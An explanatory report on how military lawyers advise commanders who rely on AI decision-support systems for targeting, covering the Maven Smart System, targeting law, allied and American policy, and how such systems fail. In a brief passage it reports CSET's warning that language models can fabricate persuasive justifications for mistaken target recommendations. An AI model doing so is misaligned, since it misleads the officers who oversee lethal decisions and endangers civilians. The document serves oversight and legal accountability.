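# Legal advice to military commanders on AI decision-support systems

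## The lawyer, the commander and the system

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse information and gives findings, rankings or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems for tasks ranging from moving spare parts to planning campaigns. In targeting, the software finds, describes and ranks possible targets, and a commander decides whether to attack. In most modern forces, commanders have a military lawyer available when they make that decision. In the United States this lawyer is a judge advocate, a uniformed officer licensed to practise law; elsewhere the usual term is legal adviser. Commanders now also need the lawyer to tell them how far the law allows anyone to rely on the software's output.

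Computers helped officers make decisions long before AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula is fixed, the same inputs always produce the same answer, and an officer could check it by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and people often struggle to trace how a given input led to a given output. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by function. Descriptive systems collect and present past data, predictive systems forecast outcomes and attach probabilities, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. One product may do all three, so a map of last night's radar emissions can appear on the same screen as a list of targets to strike first, though the list depends on far more guesswork.

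Nadibaidze and colleagues follow the International Committee of the Red Cross in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A drone that picks out a tank and dives on it is an autonomous weapon. Software that marks the tank on a map for an officer is an AI-DSS, even if the officer then sends a drone. The distinction is harder to draw in a busy headquarters, where a person who approves each recommendation within seconds may be exercising little judgment. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process AI may be used, as Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

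### The Maven Smart System

The most widely discussed American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to have software search drone video that analysts had been watching by eye. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. The system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations) and intelligence bodies among its users. The Marine Corps opened it to every level of command in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to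 all echelons*. NATO acquired it in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

Maven also contains a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, and accounts differ on what it does. Palantir added Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to its platform in late 2024. According to Klare, the combined system produces target lists by category and ranks them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other components work together and makes them easier to operate, but doesn't itself recommend targets. The article argues in part that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment can't depend on a large language model because they are older than any such model. That is a fair point about those functions, but it doesn't settle what the model contributed to target lists after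 2024, and the people who could say work on classified networks.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company insisted on limits concerning autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation that September. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that, according to Palantir's technology chief, the Pentagon has now replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with openly published ones. He speaks as a vendor, but if he is right, a lawyer who had learned how Maven's language model behaved in February was advising on a different model by October, even though the system was still called Maven.

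### From target development to assessment

Defense One relays an outline by Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, of how American forces plan a strike. The outline is not military doctrine, but it shows the order in which people take part. The notes on what Maven adds come from Defense One and Klare.

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff develop the targets. From satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources they build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. Maven does much of its work here, picking objects out of imagery and cross-referencing military databases with open sources. (An out-of-date record appears to lie behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.)
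3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with the munitions available. Maven can propose the match and identify the unit best placed to fire.
4. A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of the various strikes.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan. Maven can generate courses of action, including the direction of attack.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders, which tell units what to strike.

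Joshi's list does not include authorisation as a separate step. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, and officers are supposed to review each one before a strike order goes out, so the commander's approval belongs between the lawyer's advice and the orders. The assessment after the strike covers whether the weapon hit and whether the target needs hitting again. Maven can also process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, which returns the cycle to step two.

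The lawyer comes fourth in this outline, after software and analysts have classified the building and a weaponeer has chosen what to drop on it. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. An early mistake can therefore reach the lawyer as one line in a target file, with nothing to distinguish it from the accurate lines. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN's Lyngaas that the need for legal experts at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it, will only grow.

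When a target appears and may soon move, forces can strike it outside a war plan through a shorter cycle called dynamic targeting, and the legal consultation can be as short as one sentence. In *No Legal Objection, Per Se*, Liddick (2021) recalls the commander asking him "Any issues, Eric?" when he was legal adviser to a special operations task force on counter-terrorism missions.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count that Klare reports. One lawyer reviewing every target around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. Lawyers must have had somewhat more time than that, since commands have more than one lawyer and build part of their target databases before a war starts. Still, the software speeds up the steps before and after legal review much more than it speeds up the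 review itself.

### Three rules of targeting

The advice at step four is based largely on three rules. Suppose an AI-DSS marks a warehouse at the edge of a town as a rocket store, and a block of flats stands next to it.

*Distinction.* An attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The commander may attack the warehouse if it holds rockets. If it holds flour and serves no military purpose, it is a civilian object regardless of how the software labelled it.

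The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying fifty rockets that are ready to fire tonight might justify a risk to people in nearby flats that destroying a few empty launch tubes would not. Proportionality depends on the harm and advantage the commander expected, so counting the dead afterwards doesn't settle whether the attack was proportionate.

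*Precautions in attack.* Before and during an attack, the attacker must take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm. For the warehouse, that could mean sending a drone to look again, choosing a smaller bomb, or waiting until the flats are mostly empty. If it becomes apparent that the building is a flour store, the commander must call off the attack.

All three rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and Australia are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. The first two rules still bind American commanders through customary international law, which consists of rules that bind states through general practice that they accept as law. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists distinction and proportionality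 among the universally recognised principles of that law, and the United States is bound by the custom it recognises. The United States also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, which the Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets out, but it does not treat every detail of the Protocol's wording as custom. Much of this law is also enforceable under American domestic law, because Congress has written it into the military criminal code and a federal war crimes statute.

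### What the lawyer is there to do

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make sure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to teach them to the troops. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Evolution of Legal Counsel for Operational Commanders* describes this as a duty of commanders, but Article 82 addresses states and the parties to a conflict. It doesn't specify how many lawyers a force needs or require a lawyer's signature on each strike.

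The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has a similar arrangement under its own law-of-war programme. Baker and colleagues trace the programme to the lessons of the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers. It requires military personnel to be trained in the law of armed conflict, and it requires a legal review of new means and methods of warfare. About 5,000 judge advocates, some 0.4 per cent of the force, serve on active duty, with units at almost every level of command. The most senior, the Judge Advocates General, run the legal corps of their services and advise the leadership in Washington. Advice on strikes comes instead from the staff judge advocate of the operational command and the lawyers under that officer.

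Military lawyers sum up the relationship as "JAGs advise; commanders decide." Baker and colleagues add that the commander decides only between *lawful* options. A commander can overrule a lawyer who thinks a lawful strike unwise, but isn't free to choose an unlawful one. So the lawyer has to keep advice on what the law requires separate from advice on what is prudent. The commander may refuse "I would wait for another pass of the drone" but not "You must have this building checked," though the two may sound alike in a tense room.

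Baker and colleagues write that commanders answer for their decisions, and for everything their units do or fail to do, regardless of the legal advice they received. A Pentagon official similarly told Lyngaas that the people who operate an AI tool, and the commanders above them, must answer for whether its use is lawful.

### Why the advice has to be independent

Commanders are responsible for their decisions, so they have a practical interest in hearing about the most serious problems. One former commander told an audience at CNAS, a Washington think tank, that he wanted his judge advocate to be thorough and detailed so that he could choose where to take risk. With an AI-DSS, the most serious problem is often dull and unwelcome, such as nobody in the room knowing when anyone last checked the record behind a recommendation. Raising it takes time, and a lawyer who expects to suffer for doing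 so may leave it out. The commander then has no way to notice the omission.

American law is meant to remove that fear. Title 10 of the US Code forbids any officer or employee of the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice of the Judge Advocates General. In *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, West (2026) interprets this protection as covering subordinate judge advocates too. The lawyers' professional rules also require them to give candid advice. But judge advocates are still officers with careers. Cohen (2025), writing in the University of Colorado Law Review, argues that they should not have to give advice that may affect their own promotion, and calls the position ethically hazardous.

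This has been a public dispute since early 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior service lawyers in his first weeks in office and called them "roadblocks". Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) lists the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force legal corps among those he fired. West says Hegseth fired the Army and Air Force heads, but the Navy's had retired early. Later in 2025, Hegseth approved the temporary transfer of about 600 judge advocates to work as immigration judges.

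Hegseth argues that the legal offices had grown bloated and kept judge advocates away from commanders in the field. When he ordered a review in March 2026, he asked for "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice", Olay (2026) reported for the Pentagon's news service in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*. He also wanted civilian lawyers to take over work such as real estate and environmental claims. That change alone would give a strike cell more of its lawyer's time, but his argument is harder to reconcile with sending hundreds of judge advocates to immigration courts.

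In May he added a standing panel under the department's general counsel to review the whole military legal system. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that the Pentagon was taking oversight of the corps away from Congress. He also said that serving judge advocates had told him they were not being asked for input on the legal opinions behind the Iran war and the strikes on boats. This second-hand account concerns opinions written at the top of government, and it doesn't show that lawyers were absent when Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, vetted its targets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has told the Senate that he values independent advice from uniformed lawyers and will keep relying on it. His senior legal adviser announced in July 2026 that he would retire nearly a year before the end of his term, for what he called personal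 reasons, according to Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*.

Congress has responded through the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires a defence secretary who removes a Judge Advocate General to notify Congress and give a reason within five days. The rule applies only to the heads of the corps, so it does not cover a captain or major who advises a strike cell.

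## What a commander is required to understand

A lawyer who advises on the output of an AI-DSS has to decide how much the commander should know about the software. No treaty sets a required level of knowledge. Several policy documents since 2020 require training or understanding, but they use words such as "appropriate" or "sufficiently" without specifying how much, and the international documents are not legally binding.

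### The Declaration and the allied policies

The most specific wording is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of guidelines that the United States developed and presented in The Hague in February 2023. Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them judge whether to use a system in the circumstances and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary information or without looking for any.

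Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on the text paragraph by paragraph. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the text, and Jenks is the senior law-of-war adviser to the Army's Judge Advocate General. They take paragraph G to cover "operators and/or commanders" and to apply to decision-support systems. They also expect understanding to reduce automation bias, a claim that experiments have since tested. Paragraph G is still ambiguous, because "approving the use" of an AI-DSS could mean allowing a headquarters to install it or approving a strike that it recommended. Different officers often make those two decisions. Since the training is supposed to produce judgments suited to the context, the officer who approves the strike seems to need it at least as much as the one who approves the installation.

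Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. It creates no legal obligations and its commitments apply to states, so a commander who never received the training has broken no rule. The Declaration also provides for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and documentation that defence personnel can audit. Commanders depend on all of these, because nobody can explain a system's limitations to them unless someone has measured and recorded those limitations.

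An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the wording Australia's allies use. NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase mentions knowledge, but a separate NATO principle says AI should be appropriately understandable, and the British policy behind JSP 936 requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems *and their outputs*. The British wording goes further than the Declaration's, because an officer can know a system's general limitations without knowing why it flagged a particular warehouse.

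The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to all AI in the armed forces and the department, including AI-DSS. It makes an "Accountable Officer" responsible for each capability at each stage of its life. That officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, explain them to the next Accountable Officer before handing over, and ensure that users receive training "commensurate with the risk". The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. A commander who approves a strike is more likely to be a user, whose training depends on how someone else assessed the risk. The Cove's article criticises the policy for containing principles but no operational standard. Australian commanders in a coalition therefore work, in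 practice, to whatever standard the partner built into the tool.

### The American rules

The best-known American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as training, doctrine and procedures for each system. According to the department's summary, anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must take appropriate care. But the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover software that puts a warehouse on a list for an officer to consider and has no connection to a weapon.

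Whether the directive applies depends on what system the software is part of. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue and prioritise targets for an operator to select from. Targeting software inside a missile launcher's fire-control system therefore comes under the directive, while similar software on a headquarters laptop may not. A judge advocate needs to find out which kind of software the unit has before citing the directive's training requirement.

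The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles are more relevant to software that only recommends. One of them requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. It is uncertain how much weight the principles still carry. The administration announced a new military AI strategy in January 2026, and the Pentagon now requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order behind that requirement implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If a vendor can no longer forbid a use for which it thinks its model is unfit, commanders and others using the model need to recognise the problem themselves.

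The directive may change too. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite it by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by the end of November. When it last revised the directive, it kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment, which Scharre (2023) called a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. Lawyers will want to check whether the new version keeps that phrase.

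Congress may put some of this into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 repeats the requirement of appropriate human judgment and adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. None of the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes specifies how much commanders must know. The records and repository could still help a strike cell more than another statement about judgment would, because the staff could consult them.

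The draft is not law. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 in July, and the full Senate has not taken up the committee's text. Both bills expire unless Congress enacts a final version before 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating after Thanksgiving.

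### What the duty to verify implies

The legal duty to verify targets is a stronger reason to understand the tool than any of these policies. The duty predates the software and doesn't mention it, but a commander who relies on an AI-DSS for part of the information about a target can't verify much without knowing something about the system.

Suppose the software marks a warehouse as a rocket store because drone video showed long covered lorries arriving after dark. An intelligence officer then "confirms" the finding by watching the same video. The commander now has two reports based on the same evidence. A commander who knows that the software works from overhead video can easily spot the repetition and ask for a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted call.

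Suppose also that the software is known to mistake flour lorries for rocket carriers. Another drone pass will probably lead to the same mistake, but a view of the loading bay from the street might correct it. Somebody has to know what information the recommendation was based on and how the software tends to go wrong to choose a check that could reveal the error.

This argument shows that somebody in the headquarters needs the knowledge, but not that the commander does. It also gives no reason for anyone there to know how a neural network works.

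### Knowing how the system behaves

Functional understanding means knowing what a system takes in, what it puts out, where it fails and how to recognize a failure. It doesn't require knowing how engineers built the system. The argument for requiring only functional understanding is that a commander can act on it. An officer who knows that a system performs poorly in snow can wait for a thaw or send a scout, but knowing how many layers the network has wouldn't change the decision.

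Officers can learn what they need to know about an AI decision-support system without an engineering course. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the limits of these systems under three plain headings: whether the system's scope is clearly defined, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well people and the software perform together. The Declaration's phrase "capabilities and limitations" covers much the same knowledge.

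General knowledge of a system can't verify a particular target. If a system is wrong about one building in twenty, the commander can't tell from that error rate whether it is wrong about a given warehouse. Every source of intelligence has this limit, and commanders use what they know of a source to decide how much more evidence they need.

Functional understanding is harder to get when a system has no fixed function. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. A staff officer might ask the same language model to summarise an intercept, draft an order and suggest a route, and the model can fail differently at each task. The best solution is probably to restrict what the model is used for. If a headquarters tests it on summarising intercepts and uses it only for that, a commander can learn how it behaves.

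### Asking for reasons each time

A stricter view is that the commander needs an explanation of every output. The duty to verify applies to each target separately, and a commander who doesn't know why a building is on the list can't judge whether the reason is good. The British policy's reference to outputs gives this view some support.

The explanation may also be wrong. CSET warns that large language models can fabricate justifications and can make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. A fluent paragraph about "activity consistent with rocket storage" might persuade a tired officer more than a red dot would, even if it had little to do with how the software reached its result. Engineers could not reliably explain the results of many current models either. Taken literally, the demand for an explanation would rule out much of the software that armed forces now use, which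 some supporters of the demand would accept.

Commanders can instead ask for the provenance of the evidence, meaning where each piece of data came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it. A target file might list drone video from Tuesday, an intercepted call from Thursday and a building record last checked seven years ago. A careful commander would question the building record, even though the list doesn't explain the model's reasoning. The Australian requirement that people be able to trace the relationship between inputs and outputs supports such requests, as would the Senate draft's record-keeping rule.

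### Sharing the knowledge among the staff

CSET recommends that military units appoint a responsible-AI officer, modelled on their existing safety programmes. The officer would pass on new information about the software, teach colleagues and report incidents to higher authority. CSET also recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of units that use an AI-DSS. Britain has appointed responsible-AI officers in each component of its Ministry of Defence, but they work well above the level of a strike cell.

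Commanders already depend on weaponeers, intelligence officers and lawyers for knowledge they lack. A specialist has time to follow software updates and can stay in post when the commander moves on. Under the Declaration, the documentation need only be open to "relevant" personnel, which clearly implies some division of labour.

A specialist's knowledge has to reach the commander before the strike. The responsible-AI officer may be off duty, or may not realise that last week's software update affects tonight's target. A commander who knows nothing about the system won't know when to call that officer. Checks can also be missed because each person assumes someone else has done them. The operator assumes that the testers certified the software for use in towns, the lawyer assumes that the analyst checked the building, and the commander assumes that somebody would have reported a problem. Commanders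 are responsible for the decision whatever their staff knew, so they need to know at least enough to ask the right person and understand the answer.

### When there is no time to check

The Cove's article describes a strike recommendation that arrives at 2:47 in the morning, and its author writes as someone who has been in that situation. A coalition partner supplied the model, and the partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the lawyer has thirty of those seconds to advise. The strike goes ahead without apparent error, and the officer thinks about it for the next six months.

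On one view, training in AI doesn't help a commander who lacks the time or staff to check a system's output. The article also cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, about the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. Personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military disputes the reporting and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If that figure is right, even a well-trained officer could not have checked much in the time.

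Commanders can apply their understanding of an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) before it makes a recommendation. CSET advises them to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use one. For example, a commander who knows that the software performs poorly in towns can order in advance that no building there be struck without a second source, which gives the duty officer a rule to apply when a recommendation arrives. The commander can also refuse a strike, as The Cove's article notes, but if the target is a real rocket site, the enemy may then launch the rockets.

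Still, the objection is right about where effort should go. Teaching officers about AI does little good if they then have only ninety seconds to check its output. A lawyer who is told there is no time to check should treat that as part of the legal problem and ask why the limit is ninety seconds.

### The comparison with bombs and analysts

Commanders use many tools they couldn't build. An officer who orders a laser-guided bomb usually can't describe its circuits, and also relies on intelligence analysts, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly. If the law tolerates this, it is hard to see why it should require a technical education of commanders who use an AI-DSS.

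The comparison works as an argument against making commanders study engineering, but it is a much weaker reason for them to trust an AI-DSS the way they trust a bomb. Testers drop a bomb many times and record how far it lands from the aim point. Those figures remain useful in another country because gravity and explosives behave much the same there. Jamming can throw off a satellite-guided bomb, but planners know to ask about it. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Inferring from the traffic outside a warehouse that it holds rockets is partly a prediction about people.

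A model's errors can also change while the commander's screen looks the same. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a model that learned from desert imagery may do badly in a port city in winter. The incoming data can change when a sensor fails or the enemy puts out decoys. The vendor can also replace the software, as Palantir says it did with the language model in Maven. A new model needs new test results before a commander relies on it, just as a bomb's new guidance system would.

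Human analysts also make mistakes in unfamiliar places, and some are overconfident. But a commander can ask an analyst how long she has been watching the town, and can judge her answer from months of working with her. A language model can answer the same question, but the answer may be fabricated. A model can also mistake flour lorries for rocket carriers at every warehouse in the country in one evening, whereas an analyst would make that mistake only on her own targets, and a colleague may notice it.

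A commander needs no more engineering knowledge to use an AI decision-support system than to use a bomb, but does need more up-to-date information about how the system is performing.

### What a commander should be able to say

The most defensible standard requires a commander to have a functional understanding of the system and to know the evidence for each target, and leaves deeper technical knowledge to the staff. No official text lists what this involves, so the minimum below is based on the duty to verify and on the ways a model's errors can change. The sample answers are for a fictional system that has marked the warehouse.

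1. **What the system is for, and whether this use fits.** "It finds rocket carriers in drone video, and we're using it to judge a building." Nobody can point to test results for a use that nobody has tested.
2. **What information it uses and what it misses.** "It has video up to six hours old and the building register, but no intercepts." This shows which further sources would add something new.
3. **What the output means.** "A red mark means that the traffic resembles traffic at known rocket stores." That is a weaker claim than "there are rockets inside". If the system also gives a confidence score, the commander should know whether tests have shown that it can be read as a probability.
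4. **Where testers tried it, and how this place differs.** "They tried it in open country, and this is a town with a flour mill."
5. **Its usual mistakes, and how they look on the screen.** "It confuses flour lorries with rocket carriers, and gives them high scores." Without the second half of that answer, a commander may take the high score as reassurance.
6. **Which version is running, and what has changed.** "The vendor replaced the model on Tuesday, and our team has not retested it."
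7. **What evidence for this target came from outside the system.** "One intercepted call." If the answer is "none", the commander is relying on the software alone.
8. **Who can answer a question now, and what happens if nobody can.** "The captain at the next desk. If she doesn't know, we wait for the scout."

The Cove's article proposes a quick drill that would cover some of this. The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a warning about the data's provenance, and the commander acknowledges each by name before authorising a strike. The drill would make it harder to overlook a change of model. But a commander can repeat a version number without knowing what the new version does worse, so the drill only works if somebody has explained that beforehand.

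### What specialists can handle

- **The model's design and training method.** Engineers need this to repair or improve the software. A commander needs only the consequences, such as poor results in towns.
- **Test design and statistics.** Testers can choose the samples and do the calculations, because these take skill and time. The commander needs the result and the conditions in which they obtained it.
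- **Software settings.** Technicians can work out how many false alarms and missed targets each setting would produce. The commander should choose between them, because the choice trades risk to civilians against risk to the force.
- **Database upkeep.** No commander can check thousands of records. Intelligence staff can do that work, provided they tell the commander the age of the record behind the target under discussion.
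- **Security and contracts.** Cyber specialists can look for tampering, and procurement staff can require the vendor to announce updates. Most of this work takes place long before a strike, but a suspected intrusion or an unannounced update should reach the commander at once.
- **Legal review of the system itself.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The Australian Department of Defence tells its personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether AI in a weapon system needs one. Lawyers and engineers can settle that question during development or purchase. The commander should hear of any conditions that the reviewers attached, such as a ban on using the software in towns.

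## Finding out what a system does and how it fails

A commander can describe a system's limits only if someone has identified them, and in many headquarters that job will fall to the lawyer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) says that officials who review new weapons need not be technology experts if they understand a system well enough to follow how its developers trained it and what the test results mean. He expects them to work closely with people who know more. A judge advocate in a strike cell has less time than those officials and fewer experts nearby, so it helps to work through a fixed set of questions before the operation begins.

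### One function at a time

A single accuracy figure for Maven would not be useful. Defense One describes Maven as a collection of sub-components. Some handle a stage of the work, such as damage assessment, and others are AI models with one narrow task, such as detecting objects in satellite imagery. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, quote the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote in 2020 that dozens or hundreds of algorithms may take part in the lead-up to a strike and that some pass their findings to other machines. One component can detect lorries reliably while another that uses its output ranks warehouses badly.

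The lawyer can start by choosing a past target and asking an operator to trace it backwards, from the finished target file to the raw data. Every step where software detected, merged, scored, wrote or calculated something counts as a function, and the lawyer lists each one separately. Asking who or what produced each line of the file can reveal steps that operators tend to forget, such as an automatic translation. The lawyer then asks five questions about each function.

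1. What goes in? The answer should cover the sources, their age, and whether a person or another program supplied them. If another program did, its mistakes come along with its output.
2. What comes out? The operator should be able to state the claim in one sentence. It is often narrower than the label on the screen.
3. What will it not do? Some things the developers never built, some the vendor has blocked, and some the unit has forbidden.
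4. How does failure show? The best way to find out is to ask to see a real mistake. If nobody can produce one, the likeliest explanation is that nobody has looked for mistakes or kept a record of them.
5. Who can answer questions about it? The lawyer needs a name, a telephone number and the hours when that person is on duty. It will rarely be the same person for every function.

### Five functions in a targeting system

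The table gives typical answers for five common functions. A particular product may differ, so the answers are a starting point for the conversation with the operator.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | What it does not do | How failure shows | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in imagery | Satellite or drone images | A box and a label, such as "lorry" | Identify the cargo or the owner | A wrong label is visible to anyone who opens the image; a missed object leaves no trace | Imagery analyst, test team |
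| Merging records from several databases | Military databases, signals reports, open sources | One entry for each place or person | Check that a record is still true | Conflicting dates or duplicate entries, or a tidy entry that hides the conflict | Database manager, the analyst responsible for the record |
| Scoring or ranking targets | Merged records, detections, and weights that somebody chose | A number or an ordered list | Decide whether an attack is lawful | Often it doesn't: a wrong order looks like a right one | Staff who set the weights, vendor's engineer |
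| Summarising and drafting with a language model | Reports, intercepts, the user's instructions | Fluent text | Guarantee a source for every statement | Claims that the original lacks, missing caveats, refusals | The user, the linguist or analyst who holds the original |
| Pairing weapons with targets and estimating collateral damage | Target location and construction, weapon data, population estimates | A proposed weapon and unit, an estimate of harm | Decide whether the harm is excessive | An estimate that stays the same at noon and at midnight | Weaponeer, collateral damage analyst |

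A detection model learns from images in which people have marked and named the objects. It then draws boxes on new images where the pixels resemble those examples. For the warehouse at the edge of town, its output may be only "eleven covered lorries since midnight". Either another program or an analyst then inferred that the lorries carried rockets, and the lawyer should find out which. The developers may have trained the model only on vehicles, so an image without boxes around people doesn't show that the street is empty.

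Software merges records when it treats two entries as describing the same thing, usually because names, coordinates or telephone numbers match. It can wrongly merge records of separate things, so that two men with the same name appear as one suspect, or a flour mill is listed with the history of the rocket store next door. It can also fail to merge two entries for one building, so that the targeting staff see the entry labelled "barracks" but not the one labelled "clinic". Maven's open sources might include social media, according to Defense One. If one post copies another, the merged entry may appear to have two sources.

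A ranked list can mix up how valuable a target would be if the information is right with how likely the information is to be right. The warehouse may rank first because rockets matter a great deal, although the evidence for them is thin. Errors can also build up when one score depends on another. Buchan describes three Israeli systems from press and human rights reports. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks marked people to their homes. Where's Daddy? could correctly report that a man has come home even if Lavender was wrong to mark him. The Israeli military disputes the reporting on Lavender, but any system that combines a judgment about identity with one about location has this problem.

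Language models can serve as the interface to all the other functions. Palantir's AIP for Defense lets commanders and their subordinates chat with the software, which generates courses of action and targeting options for them to approve. Trabucco and Larsen say there is no public information about the data sources or legal rules behind the targeting options. The operator should be able to say whether an answer in the chat window came from a detection model, a database, or only the language model's guess.

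Weapon pairing and collateral damage estimates combine physics with assumptions about people. Trials can establish how far a bomb throws fragments, but it is much harder to know how many people are in the flats next door at nine in the evening. An estimate for the whole district won't show that forty relatives have moved in since the fighting started. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, say that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage into these systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible. So a target can be detected and ranked before anyone has estimated the civilian harm from striking it.

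There is little public information about how often these systems fail. Defense One's account of Maven gives no error rates, and Trabucco and Larsen say that many details of AIP's performance are unavailable. The lawyer therefore has to get the figures from the military's own testers, along with the date of each test and the version tested. An accuracy figure from 2024 applies to the 2024 model. The current model may be better, but confirming that requires a newer test.

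### Old data, new places and deception

A system can make errors because a record in its target database was once right but is now out of date, as appears to have happened at Minab. It can also make errors because its training data was mislabelled, which is harder to find. If the people who labelled the training images marked some flour lorries as rocket carriers, the model learns to do the same. If the test images have the same wrong labels, those mistakes are counted as correct answers. A lawyer can ask who labelled the test images and whether anyone checked the labels against what the lorries really carried.

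Buchan also warns about training data that is incomplete, limited, biased or synthetic. Developers generate synthetic images by computer when they have too few real ones. A synthetic image of a rocket carrier may lack the mud, damage and improvised tarpaulins of a real one, and a model trained only on such images may fail to detect the real vehicle.

Models can also fail because they learn whatever separates the examples, including things that have nothing to do with the target. Suppose most of the rocket carriers in the training images stood on sand and most of the ordinary lorries on tarmac. The model may have partly learned to recognise sand. Engineers call it overfitting when a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) raises the same risk for planning tools. The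 screen may look normal even when the system is used in an unfamiliar place. A detector that has only the labels "car", "lorry" and "rocket carrier" may well put one of them on a grain tanker.

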